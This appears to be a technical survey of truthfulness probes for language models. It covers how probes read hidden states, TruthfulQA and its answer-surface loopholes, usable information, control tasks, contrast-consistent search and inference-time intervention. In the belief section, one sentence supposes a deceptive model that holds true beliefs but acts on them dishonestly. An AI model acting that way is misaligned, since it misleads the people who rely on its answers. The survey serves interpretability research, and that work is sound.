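# Do Language Models Know More Than They Say? Truthfulness Probes, Inference-Time Intervention and Predicting What a Model Knows

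## How a language model answers and how a probe reads it

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. Before producing the first word of an answer, the network computes a long series of intermediate vectors that users never see. Since about 2022, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether an answer is true from those vectors. The probes often do well, sometimes on questions that the model gets wrong. This raises the question of whether a model's internal states hold more usable information about truth than its answers show.

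In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model whose parameters anyone can download and inspect, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. A probe reading the model's internal vectors for six candidate answers scored "Volvo Buses" highest. Whether this counts as knowledge depends largely on how the model produces its answer and how the probe computes its score.

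### From question to answer

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a table learned during training. Each vector is a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. This design is called a transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the standard architecture behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its recent models.

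Each part of a layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) follows common usage in calling the running total the residual stream. The value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer is a hidden state.

Attention heads make the first updates in a layer. At the last token of the Volvo question, a head computes a "query" vector from the hidden state and compares it with a "key" vector at that token and every earlier one. The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average "value" vectors from the same positions, and adds the result to the stream at the last token. Only attention heads move information between positions, so anything the network has computed at "Volvo" or "B58" must pass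 through them to reach the last token, where the answer begins.

The MLP layer comes next and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. On one reading that Ferrando and colleagues relate, the first matrix holds pattern detectors and the second holds what to add when a pattern is present, which makes the MLP layer something like a lookup table. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a whole layer is two additions:

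h_mid = h_old + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

h_new = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into next-token probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so with sampling the same question can get different answers on different runs. The model appends the chosen token to the input and runs again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

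A researcher can therefore take measurements at several points along the way, and they may disagree. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, gives the example of a mathematics question put to a small Qwen model. The sampled answers all gave the same wrong result, which looks like confidence, but the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

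### Building a probe

A probe takes a model's hidden states as input and leaves the model unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method for image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

To build a truth probe, a researcher gathers statements or question-answer pairs whose truth is known, runs each through the model, and saves the hidden state h at a fixed layer and token position. Each example carries a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. Logistic regression then searches for a vector of weights w and a constant b that make

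p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

come out near 1 for true examples and near 0 for false ones. Here w·h is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Geometrically w is a direction, and the probe scores an example by how far along that direction its hidden state lies.

The choice of token affects what a probe detects. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read the hidden state at the full stop that ends a statement. When they read the last word instead, the main variation sometimes reflected the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) read the last token of a question followed by an answer, and trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head. They then added vectors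 to some of those outputs to make the model's answers more truthful. A question-only probe reads the state before the model produces any answer token, so it can predict whether the model will answer correctly but cannot assess a particular answer.

A linear probe should be judged only on held-out examples, because it can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when hidden states have more coordinates than there are training examples. Gekhman and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 2,000 questions, picked the best layer on a small development set, and tested it on about 1,700 other questions. They also filtered the training questions to keep facts from leaking into the test.

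Even when a probe has good held-out accuracy, it shows only that a flat boundary can separate the labels at that point in the network. The network may never have learned the property, or may never use it. Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the random layers alone reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%.

### The mean-difference direction

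A simpler way to get a direction without fitting is to subtract the average hidden state of the false examples from that of the true ones. Li and colleagues call this mean-difference direction "mass mean shift".

The difference between the mean hidden states of true and false statements can point in a different direction from the one logistic regression finds. Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates. A true statement adds (1, 0) to it and a false one adds (−1, 0). An unrelated property, such as how common the topic is, adds (f, f), where f varies widely between statements but has the same distribution in both groups. Because f cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other, the mean difference is (2, 0), exactly the direction of truth. This direction is a mediocre classifier, because the score along it also changes with f. Logistic regression tends towards the weights (1, −1),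 which subtract the second coordinate from the first. This cancels f and separates the two groups perfectly. But moving a hidden state along (1, −1) changes f as well as truth, so it is a poor direction for changing truth alone.

Marks and Tegmark make this argument in general form. They also correct the mean difference by multiplying it by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which recovers the useful tilt when the test examples resemble the training examples. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) accordingly calls mean-difference probes "geometry-oriented" and logistic regression "statistics-based". In practice, mean-difference probes are attractive for editing a model and logistic regression for reading one, although Marks and Tegmark found the two about equally accurate as classifiers.

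### Measuring how well a score ranks answers

Accuracy depends on where one puts the cut-off between "true" and "false". Much of this literature therefore reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three false answers the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three false scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the true answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

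AUROC measures only how the scores are ordered. Dividing every score in the example by ten would leave it at 0.83, although a cut-off at 0.5 would then reject every answer. The result also depends on which examples are paired. Researchers usually compute AUROC over a whole dataset, but Gekhman and colleagues warn that a score can behave quite differently across questions than within a single question. A score that only separated easy questions from hard ones would have a fairly good AUROC on the pooled data, because right answers are more common on easy questions, but it would not help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

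### Scores from the output alone

A probe's score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Later sections compare probes with output baselines, which use only the model's token probabilities or its written replies.

The most direct measure is answer probability, the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of an answer in turn. It penalises length, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one. Length-normalised probability corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the n-th root of their product for an answer of n tokens. The correction can reverse a ranking. A two-token answer with probability 0.5 at each token has an answer probability of 0.25, slightly higher than the 0.24 of a four-token answer with probability 0.7 at each token. After normalisation the scores are 0.5 and 0.7,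 so the longer answer ranks higher.

Both of these measure how likely the model is to produce an answer, while other baselines ask the model to judge answers. A researcher can label several candidate answers with letters and have the model choose a letter, which lets it compare them. For P(True), the researcher shows the model one proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the score. Gekhman and colleagues had the model reply with A for correct or B for incorrect, and computed the probability over those two tokens only. For stated confidence, the researcher asks the model to write down a number. Gekhman and colleagues tried scales of 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, found that all did poorly on their factual questions, and used P(True) instead.

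### TruthfulQA

Much of the early work on truthfulness inside models, including inference-time intervention, relies on one test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and conspiracies. The questions target what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because they are frequent in the human text it learned from. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only "You smash a mirror."

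The researchers designed the questions to draw false answers from language models. They tested draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they didn't test. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a human with internet access, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

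"Truthful" here means that an answer asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both, far fewer than were truthful. Free-form answers are scored either by human raters or by "GPT-judge", a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human verdicts, which matched those verdicts 90–96% of the time. Li and colleagues mainly use "true\*informative", the truthful score multiplied by the informative score, so a model that always declines to comment scores zero despite being fully truthful. In their own blind check, they found that GPT-judge slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness.

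The multiple-choice scores don't require the model to write anything. The original one computes the model's probability for each reference answer and reports the share that falls on the true ones. Another, MC1, compares one true answer with four or five false ones and counts a success when the true answer has the highest probability. Many later users instead showed the model all the options at once. This created a loophole, because several of the false options often paraphrase one another, which makes the true answer stand out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, the pen name of Alex Turner, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded in January 2025 with *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, which pairs each true answer with a single false one. They reported that nearly all models scored higher on the new version,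 which suggests that models had not been exploiting the loophole much. The strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level, so the test is now much less demanding than it was for the models of 2021.

The new version is flawed because surface features of the answers help reveal which ones are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six such features, including word count, hedging and the number of negations, again with the question hidden. On the 790 pairs it reached an accuracy of 0.689 and an AUROC of 0.715. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Some of that difference is natural, since the right reply to a misconception is often "no". But hidden states are likely to carry information about negation and length too, and a probe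 trained on these answers can pick it up. The baseline accuracy for a truth probe on the binary version is therefore closer to 0.69 than to 0.5. Namjoo and colleagues have also released a subset of 476 pairs on which the same six features do barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.528.

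## What it means for a hidden state to hold more than the output

In one sense, a model's hidden states always hold at least as much information as its answer, because the model computes the answer from them. This would be true even if the model knew nothing. The claim that a model knows more than it says therefore needs a narrower definition of information that counts only what a simple probe can extract.

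### Why later layers cannot add information

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, treats information as a reduction in uncertainty. Let T be an unknown, such as whether a statement is true, and let R be something one can read, such as a hidden state. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand, which is one bit if true and false are equally likely. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading R. The difference is the mutual information:

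I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The data-processing inequality states that for any function c,

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

so nothing computed from R alone can be more informative about T than R was. Let R be the hidden states of one layer at all token positions. Everything downstream, including the next-token probabilities, is a function of R and cannot carry more information about truth. By the same argument, no layer can carry more than the text of the prompt. The inequality applies only to the complete state. A single position can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention heads bring it in from elsewhere.

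Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded from this, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, that if no two sentences produce the same vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, which is awkward for anyone who probes a network for grammar. They considered it a mild assumption that different sentences produce different vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version of it for the kind of transformer that generates text. With randomly initialised parameters and ordinary training, two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. They found no identical states in a search through about five billion pairs of prompts. Their algorithm also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without an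 error, from the hidden states of one layer of GPT-2 Small.

Given how the world is, the text of a clear factual statement determines whether it is true, so the text contains full Shannon information about its own truth. A reader who has never heard of Volvo can't tell whether a statement about it is true, but mutual information assumes an ideal reader who already knows which statements are true. A single output token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits, while the last hidden state is enough to identify the whole prompt. In Shannon's terms, the hidden state therefore nearly always holds more than the answer, regardless of what the model knows.

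### Information that a simple reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense the messages are highly informative about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them. To a reader who cannot break the code they are worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. Each rule f looks at an input x and gives a probability to every possible value of y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve:

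H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f\[x\](y)

V-information, or usable information, is how much access to X lowers this figure:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where ∅ means that the rule sees no input. Suppose half the statements in a set are true. Without input, the best rule answers 0.5 every time, which costs one bit per statement. If the best linear probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, the cost falls to −log₂(0.9), or about 0.15 bits. The hidden state then has 0.85 bits of usable information about truth for linear readers.

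When V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information. For smaller sets, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so processing can increase usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and a layer of a neural network can too. This doesn't contradict Shannon's theory because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

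A hidden state can also hold information supplied by the model's parameters, which comes much closer to what people mean when they say that a model knows something. A linear classifier given only the words of a statement about the Volvo B58 has little chance of telling whether the statement is true. The model's parameters can connect "B58" to a manufacturer, and a linear probe may then be able to read the result from the hidden state.

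Usable information can also decrease from one layer to the next. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) found that Meta's Llama models generally have more usable information in their intermediate layers than in the final one. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared layers on 32 tasks that use hidden states as summaries of a text, and intermediate layers often beat the last by up to 16%. The last layers serve next-token prediction, and *Where meaning lives* (2026) cautions that the information may still be there even if a linear probe does worse on them. It is therefore normal for a probe to do better on a middle layer of a transformer than on the last one, and this is no sign that the model is withholding anything.

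### Which reader to choose

Usable information depends on the choice of V, and researchers disagree about that choice. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex. Their reason is that a probe's average surprise, H_q(T | R), can only overestimate the true uncertainty, so that

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

and a better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the truth. On this view it makes no difference whether a hidden state encodes a property or the probe has learned to work it out. But they also concede that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the network. In their experiments with BERT, an earlier language model from Google, the estimates for parts of speech beat those from context-free word vectors in only five of eleven languages. Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity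 and reflects the difficulty of training probes on limited data. They ended by urging researchers to define "ease of extraction".

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that the goal of probing was never to measure mutual information. They treat a probe as an estimate of V-information, and the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. A linear truth probe tests the hypothesis that truth lies along a direction. Their view is the better one for questions about knowledge, because a hidden state identifies the prompt. A probe as powerful as another language model could in principle recover the question and answer it from its own knowledge, so its success would not be evidence about the model under study.

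Hewitt and colleagues also propose a way to measure what a hidden state adds to a baseline. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the hidden state together, then take the difference in performance. This method would work well for comparing a hidden state with a model's output, because the output scores would be the baseline and both probes would learn from the same labels.

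The model's own output matrix, normally applied only to the last layer, can also be used to decode hidden states from other layers. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, applied the matrix at every layer and compared it with a linear probe at predicting the next token of a reference solution. In early layers, the probe did better than a rule that ignores the hidden state, while the output matrix did worse than that rule. The gap between the probe and the matrix narrowed with depth. Two detection methods based on reinforcement learning lowered the output matrix's score by up to 0.83 nats (about 1.2 bits) but changed the probe's score by no more than 0.10 nats. Training can evidently change what a model expresses with little effect on what a probe can decode.

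### A toy example

Suppose that a question has one correct and one wrong answer, and that the model's preference depends on only two features of its hidden states. One feature tracks truth. The other tracks familiarity, meaning how common the answer was in the training text. Let t be the correct answer's value on the truth feature minus the wrong answer's, and let f be the same difference for familiarity. The correct answer's margin over the wrong one is

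margin = 0.2t + f

and the model answers correctly when the margin is positive. Say that t = 1, so the truth feature favours the correct answer, and f = −0.8, because the correct answer is less familiar. The margin is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the model gets the question wrong, although a probe on t would pick the correct answer. The Volvo question may be a case of this kind, with BMW as the more familiar name.

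A probe that has nothing to do with truth could produce the same result. Suppose a test has ten questions, and the familiar answer is wrong on nine (f = −0.8) and right on one (f = 0.8). Suppose the truth feature is also imperfect, with t = 1 on nine questions and t = −1 on one. A probe on t scores 90%, and so does a probe on −f, which picks the less familiar answer. The model scores 10%, because f always outweighs 0.2t. Judged by accuracy alone, either probe would seem to have uncovered a great deal of knowledge that the model doesn't express.

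Only a different mix of questions separates the two probes:

| Questions on which the familiar answer is wrong | Model's output | Probe on t | Probe on −f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

TruthfulQA resembles the top row because Lin and colleagues wrote its questions to elicit false answers that are common in human text. If a probe beats the model's output on TruthfulQA, part of its lead may come from picking unfamiliar answers. In the top row, a classifier trained on labelled examples using only the model's margin, without the hidden states, would learn to reverse the margin's sign and would also score 90%.

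### What the labels teach the probe

The reversed margin suggests that many comparisons are unfair, because only the probe learns from labelled examples. Gekhman and colleagues, for instance, used their labelled training questions only for the internal probe. A probe can learn from labels which kinds of answer tend to be right in a particular dataset, and can use that pattern without using any information the model holds about the individual question.

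Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "noun" and "verb". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these tags from text, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

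In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real tags but also 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore reflect how easily a probe can recognise the word there, rather than a better encoding of grammar.

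Pimentel and colleagues object that memorisation is part of knowing a language, so it is odd to prefer probes that memorise poorly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate the probe's own contribution, after a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% on a control task.

Truth probes need a different control because a statement, unlike a word, usually appears only once in a dataset. If statements were labelled at random, any probe would score at chance on held-out examples, however much it could memorise. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as a topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control in this way for probes that predict whether a hidden state taken from a written-out chain of reasoning will help the model when transplanted into another run.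 States from earlier in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the layers studied outperformed the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A control task can show that a probe depends on something in the hidden state, but not what that something is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. In the toy example, the probe on −f would be highly selective because familiarity predicts the real labels and fails on random ones, yet the probe does not measure truth. Distinguishing truth from rival properties such as familiarity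 requires examples on which they predict different labels.

### Decodable, used and believed

If a probe passes such tests and does detect truth, then truth can be decoded from the hidden state. The model may or may not use this information to produce an answer.

In the toy example, the model uses t weakly. Changing t from 1 to −1 lowers the margin from −0.6 to −1.0. If the margin is the logarithm of the odds, the probability of the correct answer drops from 0.35 to 0.27. Raising t to 5 would make the margin positive and correct the answer, which is roughly what inference-time intervention attempts. If the weight of 0.2 were zero instead, the probe on t would be exactly as accurate, but changing t would have no effect on the answer. Probing alone therefore cannot distinguish these two models, and one has to change the hidden state and observe the effect on the output.

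A probe can easily decode a property that hardly affects the model's output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's hidden states and found that how well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much removing it changed BERT's predictions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied transformers that process strings of brackets, a task for which the correct procedure is known exactly. Probes could decode nesting depth, distance and the most recent bracket still open, which is the top of the stack. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the top bracket ruined it.

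A model can also use information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found that some middle-layer states influenced the count although probes could barely read it from them. A poor probe result is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks or ignores a piece of information.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) bears more directly on unexpressed knowledge. On trials where a model had chosen the wrong value from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate of guessing. The paper describes the information as "present but not used". The probe result shows that the information was present, but the wrong answers show only that it did not determine the model's choice, as with t in the toy example.

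Information in a hidden state may also not show up in the output for different reasons. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page of personal research notes from Oliver's Notes, mentions later attention heads that suppress a token earlier layers favoured, and models that spread their probability over several wordings of the same answer. In the second case, the model does use the information, but a baseline that scores only one wording will underrate the model.

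### Conditions for belief

Saying that a model believes the answer a probe finds is an even stronger claim. One philosophical tradition ties representation to carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that on such theories nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But carrying information is too weak a test for belief, because the text of a prompt also carries information about truth in Shannon's sense.

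Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a stricter standard, under which an internal representation counts as belief-like to the degree that it has accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe, such as paying them for accurate forecasts, don't work on a model, which cannot receive money. They also reject the argument that a system built to predict words cannot have beliefs. They argue that evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth because doing so helped them reproduce.

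Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on matters where one would expect the model to be right, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can only test this on settled questions, where "true" coincides with "accepted by scientists" and "easy to verify online". The condition also fits poorly with how people train probes, because a model can hold false beliefs, and a probe trained on truth labels is penalised whenever it faithfully reports one. Herrmann and Levinstein accept true beliefs as a starting point and hope to extend the method to false ones later.

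To be coherent, the beliefs must roughly obey logic and probability, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "A and B". We can check this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident of both "even" and "odd". A measure of familiarity would probably fail this test, since a statement and its negation mention the same familiar things. A measure of whether most Westerners believe a statement might well pass, so coherence is not sufficient either.

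How coherent a model's beliefs must be is a matter of judgement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether probe-defined beliefs about pairs of statements satisfied four inequalities from probability theory. In every model and subject area, at most 0.206% of the pairs satisfied all four. But the tolerance was one part in a hundred million, a standard human beliefs would not meet. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for approximate coherence, so the size of the violations matters more than how often they occur.

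Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is for the researcher's benefit. A model that tracked truth differently for each topic could still have beliefs of a sort, but nobody could read them in a new area. A decoder that used later layers for more complex sentences would still count as uniform if it worked on every subject. In the toy example, uniformity is the condition that the probe on −f fails, because the probe stops working once familiar answers are usually right.

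The use criterion requires that the representation affect the output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If an intervention pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start recommending the newspaper. However, the effect of a belief depends on the system's goals. A deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but would act on them differently. An unchanged answer also doesn't rule out use, since reversing t in the toy example leaves the model just as wrong as before.

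More recent work casts some doubt on the premise that behaviour reveals little about a model's beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a belief for each case from many of a model's responses, and also asked the model to state a single probability. For the best models, the stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of the full inferred belief; for weak models, it had considerably less. This suggests that capable models can report the beliefs that guide their behaviour fairly well. The study cannot rule out knowledge that only a probe would find, because it inferred the beliefs from outputs.

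## Probes trained on true and false statements

Probes trained to tell true sentences from false ones have reached accuracies from about 70% to over 95%. How far these scores reflect truth depends on the sentences, the layer and token the probe reads, and what else differs between the true and false examples.

### Finding a direction without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an influential early probe, is trained without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) because they wanted a method that would still work on questions people cannot answer reliably. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right answers to the same question.

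The method completes each question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saves a hidden state for each version. All the "yes" states have the word "yes" in common, so the method subtracts the average "yes" state from each of them, and does the same for "no". A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all questions:

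L_consistency = \[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)\]²

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet that condition, so a second term, the confidence loss, is low only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two values of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A probe that reversed true and false could have an equally low loss, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept the better score.

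*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* reports tests of six models on ten datasets, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to common-sense reasoning. The averages exclude one model because it had already been trained on nine of the datasets. For the other five, contrast-consistent search (CCS) averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after an adjustment that balanced the two answers. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

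Burns and colleagues found a more striking result with UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of the model's output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the encoder's states went from 82.1% to 83.8%, but on the decoder's states it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The model may have kept track of the truth while imitating errors, or the unusual input may simply have disturbed its output, since a prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect.

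The main objection to CCS is that properties other than truth also reverse between "yes" and "no". Suppose every question mentions which answer Alice prefers. A probe that detects Alice's answer gives 1 to one version and 0 to the other, so both losses are zero whether or not Alice is right. A low loss therefore does not prove that a probe has found truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) identified classes of such features and showed that, in practice, unsupervised methods can pick up other prominent features of a text instead of truth. Researchers still build on the two losses, as in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025).

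### Labelled statements and new topics

A probe trained on labeled statements might learn only which words go with "true" in one subject. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, therefore trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. Their 6,084 statements covered cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They made most of the false ones by replacing a correct value with one from another row of a table, for example by giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers.

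At the best layer, the probe's accuracy averaged 71.0% for OPT-6.7b and 83.0% for LLaMA 2 7B, two models from Meta. For LLaMA 2 it was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements, a gap Azaria and Mitchell attribute to how often each topic appears in training text. The same classifier trained on BERT's vectors got 54%, so the wording of the statements explains little of the result. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it whether a statement was true also gave 54%, but this baseline is weak because OPT was poor at following instructions of any kind, and the probe learned from thousands of labelled statements while the prompt contained at most five.

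Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model commits to its output one token at a time, which could explain why it writes a sentence that its own hidden states indicate is false. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest. The error may be easy to detect once the sentence is complete, even though the first few words made it hard to avoid.

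The probe was less accurate on statements that the language model wrote itself. OPT wrote 245 factual statements, of which 48.6% were true. The probe labelled about 70% of all the statements true, and its accuracy at the best layer was 64%. Using some of the statements to choose a stricter cut-off for labelling a statement true raised its accuracy to 71%.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether such probes detect truth or just probable text. They used simple statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary, with negated versions of some. For plain statements about cities, the probability LLaMA 2 70B assigned to the text had a correlation of 0.85 with truth. For negated ones the correlation was −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. They then trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely endings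 in text that made no factual claims. On datasets where probable statements tend to be false, this probe did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones. Probes trained on number comparisons scored above 95% on Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models (13 and 70 billion parameters).

The direction separating true from false statements was more general in the larger model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along the same direction. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model could therefore have found something specific to that kind of sentence.

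Marks and Tegmark also added their directions to the hidden states of false statements, subtracted them from those of true ones, and measured how much the model's true-or-false output changed. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean-difference direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. Logistic regression classified statements about as accurately, but its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52. This supports using mean differences for editing. However, the direction learned from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor truth classifier. In the Spanish vocabulary statements used for this test, truth and probability correlate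 at 0.95, so a change in output does not show that the direction represents truth.

### One probe per attention head

Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. They joined each TruthfulQA question to each of its reference answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs, and saved every head's output at the last token. They trained the probes on four fifths of the pairs and used the rest for validation.

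Probes on most heads scored close to chance. The best, on head 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy, and a single probe on the outputs of all heads together reached 84.4%. Li and colleagues also trained a second probe on the best head, with its direction constrained to be at right angles to the first. The second probe also beat chance, so the information about truth lay along more than one direction.

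Inference-Time Intervention gives 50% as the accuracy of random guessing, but each question has on average 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, so a classifier that labeled every answer false would be right about 56% of the time. The best head therefore beats this baseline by about 27 points. Picking the best of 1,024 probes on the same validation pairs inflates that margin, but not by much. With about 1,180 pairs, the best of a thousand useless probes would score roughly five points above the baseline by chance.

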